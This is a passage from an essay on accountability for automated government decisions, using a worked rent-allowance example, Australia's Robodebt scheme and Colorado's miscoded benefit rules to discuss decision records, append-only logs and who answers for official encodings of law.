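| Monitoring | Most flags are wrong and nobody notices | The manager in charge of the monitor | The share of flags that reviewers dismiss, and checks of unflagged files |
| Refusal to correct | A tribunal rejects a reading, but the office keeps using it | The head of the office | The rulings received, with the date and content of each response |

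A tenant usually can't tell which of these happened, so she should have to deal only with the office, as the patient deals with the hospital. The office can then look for the source of the error.

Refusal to correct should be treated separately from the other errors because it makes them deliberate. A developer can leave out a lower limit by accident, but once someone has reported the omission to a person with the authority to fix it, that person is choosing whether to leave it there.

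### A false debt of 300 euros

Suppose a tenant earns 3,000 euros a month from January to June and nothing from July to December. She claims the rent allowance only for the six months without income, and the office correctly pays her 150 euros a month. The next year, the tax authority informs the office that she earned 18,000 euros. A program divides this by 12 and assumes that she earned 1,500 euros every month:

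```
correct:     6 × 150                             = 900
averaged:    6 × (150 − 0.10 × (1,500 − 1,000))  = 600
false debt:  900 − 600                           = 300
```

The tax authority's figure and the payment formula are both correct. The error is interpreting "income" as a twelfth of annual income in a scheme that pays by the month. If the legal officer approved this interpretation, she is responsible for it. If a developer introduced it without asking anyone, the IT department is responsible for the code, but the office still answers to the tenant.

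Many test cases would miss the problem. A tenant who earns 1,500 euros every month is entitled to 100 euros a month with or without averaging. Someone who earns 1,600 euros for six months and nothing for the other six averages 800, which is below the threshold, so the program finds no debt. A tester needs a case with uneven income and an average above 1,000 euros.

Averaging can also err in the tenant's favour. If she had claimed the allowance for the whole year, she would have been entitled to 900 euros, because the payment falls to 0 at an income of 3,000. The averaged calculation gives 12 × 100 = 1,200 euros, so the office would appear to owe her another 300. A program that searches only for overpayments would ignore this result and act on the errors that hurt tenants.

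### Robodebt

For about four years, Australia recovered social security payments under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services took people's annual earnings from tax data and spread them evenly over the fortnights of the year or of a period of employment. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that if the average exceeded the income someone had reported for a fortnight, the department invited them to disprove it and demanded repayment if they couldn't. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongfully recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people.

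A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes failures of every kind listed in the table of origins.

The statute clearly based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the statute. In February 2015, ministers received a document noting that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the Cabinet proposal no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Averaging was therefore a policy that officials had received advice against, rather than a programmer's misreading of the statute.

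The code had its own faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had declared, counted earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names, and mishandled certain allowances. The department had not tested the screens with users. But fixing these problems would not have stopped the program from producing false debts, because the averaging led to them even when the code carried it out correctly.

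The department also changed how it used the tax data. Previously, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies with the tax data a year. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked her employers for details. Under Robodebt, the tax data was enough to establish a debt from up to five years earlier unless the recipient could refute it, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months.

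Debts were hard to refute for other reasons too. The letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out, and the department had deliberately left out its compliance staff's telephone number. Some letters went to old addresses. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so managers should have realised that most debts would be based on averages. They introduced the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating those pilots.

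Outside scrutiny did not correct the scheme either. Many tribunal decisions rejected averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The government did not abandon debts based solely on averages until its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the method were unlawful.

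IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". This is convincing for individual cases, since an officer who phoned a seasonal worker would probably have learned that she had earned nothing that month. It explains less about how the scheme began and survived. People designed the scheme, received the legal warnings and defended it, so the most serious failures were institutional.

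### Colorado's mistranslated rules

*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron, describes a case in which the code played a much larger part. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised.

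Colorado's error came from translating the legislation into code unfaithfully, and a lawyer who compared the two could have found the invented limits. In Australia, Robodebt produced unlawful debts even though its design was implemented faithfully. Lawyers had already found that the design conflicted with the legislation, but nobody could stop the project when officials ignored the lawyers.

Colorado's institutions also failed, because officials put the system into service and relied on it. Citron's main objection is that the programmers had in effect made new policy. If the state had wanted an asset limit for cancer patients, it would have had to announce the change and let the public comment, but this limit existed only in the code, so nobody could comment on it.

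### Explanation, repair and punishment after Robodebt

Different bodies handled the consequences of Robodebt. The government cancelled the debts that relied on averages, promised to repay the money, and in 2020 settled with the victims for 1.2 billion dollars. The Royal Commission obtained explanations from 115 witnesses and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

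That commission at first declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reported. It opened an investigation in April 2025, and in 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. One of the two was the official who misled the Ombudsman. The other, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet.

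The commission referred neither of them for prosecution. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions from the investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings. This is a practical reason to keep accountability separate from punishment. A procedure that obtains candid explanations may produce evidence that prosecutors cannot use, so a government that also wants to prosecute has to plan for that.

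The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also made recommendations about automated decisions in general. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain their automated processes in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms, and it proposed a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had committed only to considering the legal framework and the audit body.

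Progress on openness has been slow. In October 2025 Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies legally authorized to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published guidelines on it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Some of the other 19 may not automate anything, but people dealing with them can't easily find out. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such harm. The tribunal cases support his argument, since individual victories did not stop the scheme.

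### A minimum decision record

To let tenants and tribunals check its decisions, the office should create a record when it makes each one. Citron likewise recommended that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind their decisions. For the false debt of 300 euros, a minimum record would look like this:

| Entry | Content for the false debt |
|---|---|
| Facts and their origin | Income of 1,500 euros a month, calculated from an annual figure of 18,000 from the tax authority and not confirmed by the tenant |
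| Rule version | Provision 1 with the threshold of 1,000 euros |
| Interpretation | Monthly income means annual income divided by 12; the name of the person who approved this, the date and the reason |
| Powers used | The office decided to recover 300 euros under provision 3; nobody has considered a waiver under provision 4 |
| Overrides | The calculated average replaced the tenant's own reports of 0 euros for July to December |
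| Route of appeal | The tenant can object within six weeks; the name of the reviewer, and whether deductions stop in the meantime |

A reviewer could find the mistake from the entries on facts and overrides alone. The office discarded six reports from the tenant in favour of a number nobody had observed. If the record contained only "income: 1,500", the reviewer would have no reason to doubt it. The office should therefore mark calculated facts differently from reported ones.

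The record should also identify which steps a program carried out. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* notes that a program can make a decision, recommend one, guide an official through the law or establish some of the facts. An entry reading "Decided by a caseworker" would be misleading if the caseworker had merely accepted a recommendation based on facts the program had calculated.

An office should also keep its evidence for at least as long as it can reopen the case. If the law allows it to recover debts for six years, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended for Australia, the office needs the record for six years. Under Robodebt, the government asked people for old payslips that they had had no reason to keep. When the evidence has gone, the office should bear the loss, because the tenant could not have known that she would need it.

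Even a complete set of these records would not have contained the legal advice of 2014, so an office also needs to document how it designed the procedure. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies record the basis for the assumptions behind such measures. It also wanted them to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Without this requirement, officials can leave unwelcome advice in draft and claim that they never formally received it.

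### What an append-only log proves

An append-only log lets people add entries but not change or delete old ones. One common design gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and from the previous fingerprint:

```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

H is a function whose result changes if even one character of its input changes. Suppose an auditor receives h3 on 1 July. If an administrator edits entry 1 in August, recalculation will no longer produce h3, so the auditor will know that someone has tampered with the log. She can therefore prove that the three entries existed by 1 July, in that order and with that wording.

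The proof depends on the auditor's copy. If the administrator holds the only copy of the log and its fingerprints, he can edit entry 1 and recalculate everything after it. He can also remove entries added since 1 July without changing h3, so the office should send fingerprints to the auditor often, perhaps every day.

The log does not prove that an entry is true, since it would preserve a wrong figure such as the average income of 1,500 euros. It also doesn't prove that the decision was lawful, that the person whose login appears made the entry, or that the log is complete. For example, a manager who tells a caseworker over the phone to ignore an objection leaves no entry. The office can reduce the problem of missing entries by giving tenants a numbered receipt for every objection. A tenant whose receipt has no matching entry then has evidence of the omission.

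A log of this kind could have revealed that the Robodebt system was deleting declared income. It would have helped less with the legal problem, because the important documents existed and officials misled the people entitled to know about them. The Royal Commission recommended that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with the department under investigation, which is useful here because the body holding the department to account would then have its own record.

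Permanent logs also make it hard to handle personal data, which the office may have to correct or erase. The office can store the tenant's details in a separate file and log only the file's fingerprint, computed with a random value mixed in so that nobody can guess the details by trial and error. A correction is then added as a new entry, and the old entry still proves that the office once relied on a different version.

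### Who answers for an official encoding

These relations become harder to maintain when many offices use the same encoding. Sileno argues that the organisations that use such software should be primarily responsible for the choices built into it about what a law means and who may intervene. He therefore objects to a strong central standard, because it gives those organisations an excuse to avoid this responsibility and because its errors spread.

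A calculation helps separate these two objections. Suppose 20 cities run the rent allowance, and any team that encodes it has a 10% chance of averaging income by mistake. With one official encoding, there is a 10% chance that all 20 cities make the mistake, and otherwise none do. With 20 independent encodings, the chance that at least one city makes it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The average number of cities affected is two in both cases.

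On these assumptions, a central encoding makes errors rarer and larger without increasing their expected number. They may also be harder to detect. With 20 separate programs, a tenant with uneven income would get different answers from different programs, and someone could investigate why. But the cities could pool their money to hire one careful team. If that reduced the chance of a mistake to 2%, the average number of cities affected would fall from two to 0.4. Separate encodings also lose much of their advantage if several cities buy from the same supplier and share its mistakes.

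Robodebt partly supports each side, although it was one agency's system rather than an official encoding for others to use. A single unlawful method reached hundreds of thousands of people, the spread that Sileno fears. But when the government finally abandoned the method, one decision covered all of them. With 20 separate programs, people in some cities might have waited much longer.

The denial of responsibility is a more serious objection, but the institution can address it without giving up the official encoding. The publisher should answer for the claim that the code matches the enacted text, which Chopra and Singh would call a dialectical commitment. Each city should still answer to its tenants for the facts it enters, the decision it makes and the repair of any mistake, and could then seek compensation from the publisher. A city could explain an error by saying that it used the official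 code, but it would still have to repay the tenant.

This arrangement is fair to the cities only if each can suspend a rule it believes is wrong and the publisher has to respond by a fixed date. The publisher should also pay a second team to encode the scheme independently, to restore some of the comparison lost with a single encoding. Sileno's alternative, a common structure that each organisation fills with its own rules, keeps responsibility local without these extra duties, but every city would have to pay for its own translation.

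An official encoding on these terms seems better for a calculation such as provision 1, because the cities have little reason to differ and one correction can reach all of them. Sileno's objection is stronger for waivers, since a central definition of "unreasonable" would give officials an excuse not to consider each tenant's circumstances. A city that uses the official code should record the version used for each decision, so that it can find the tenants it has to repay when the publisher corrects an error.
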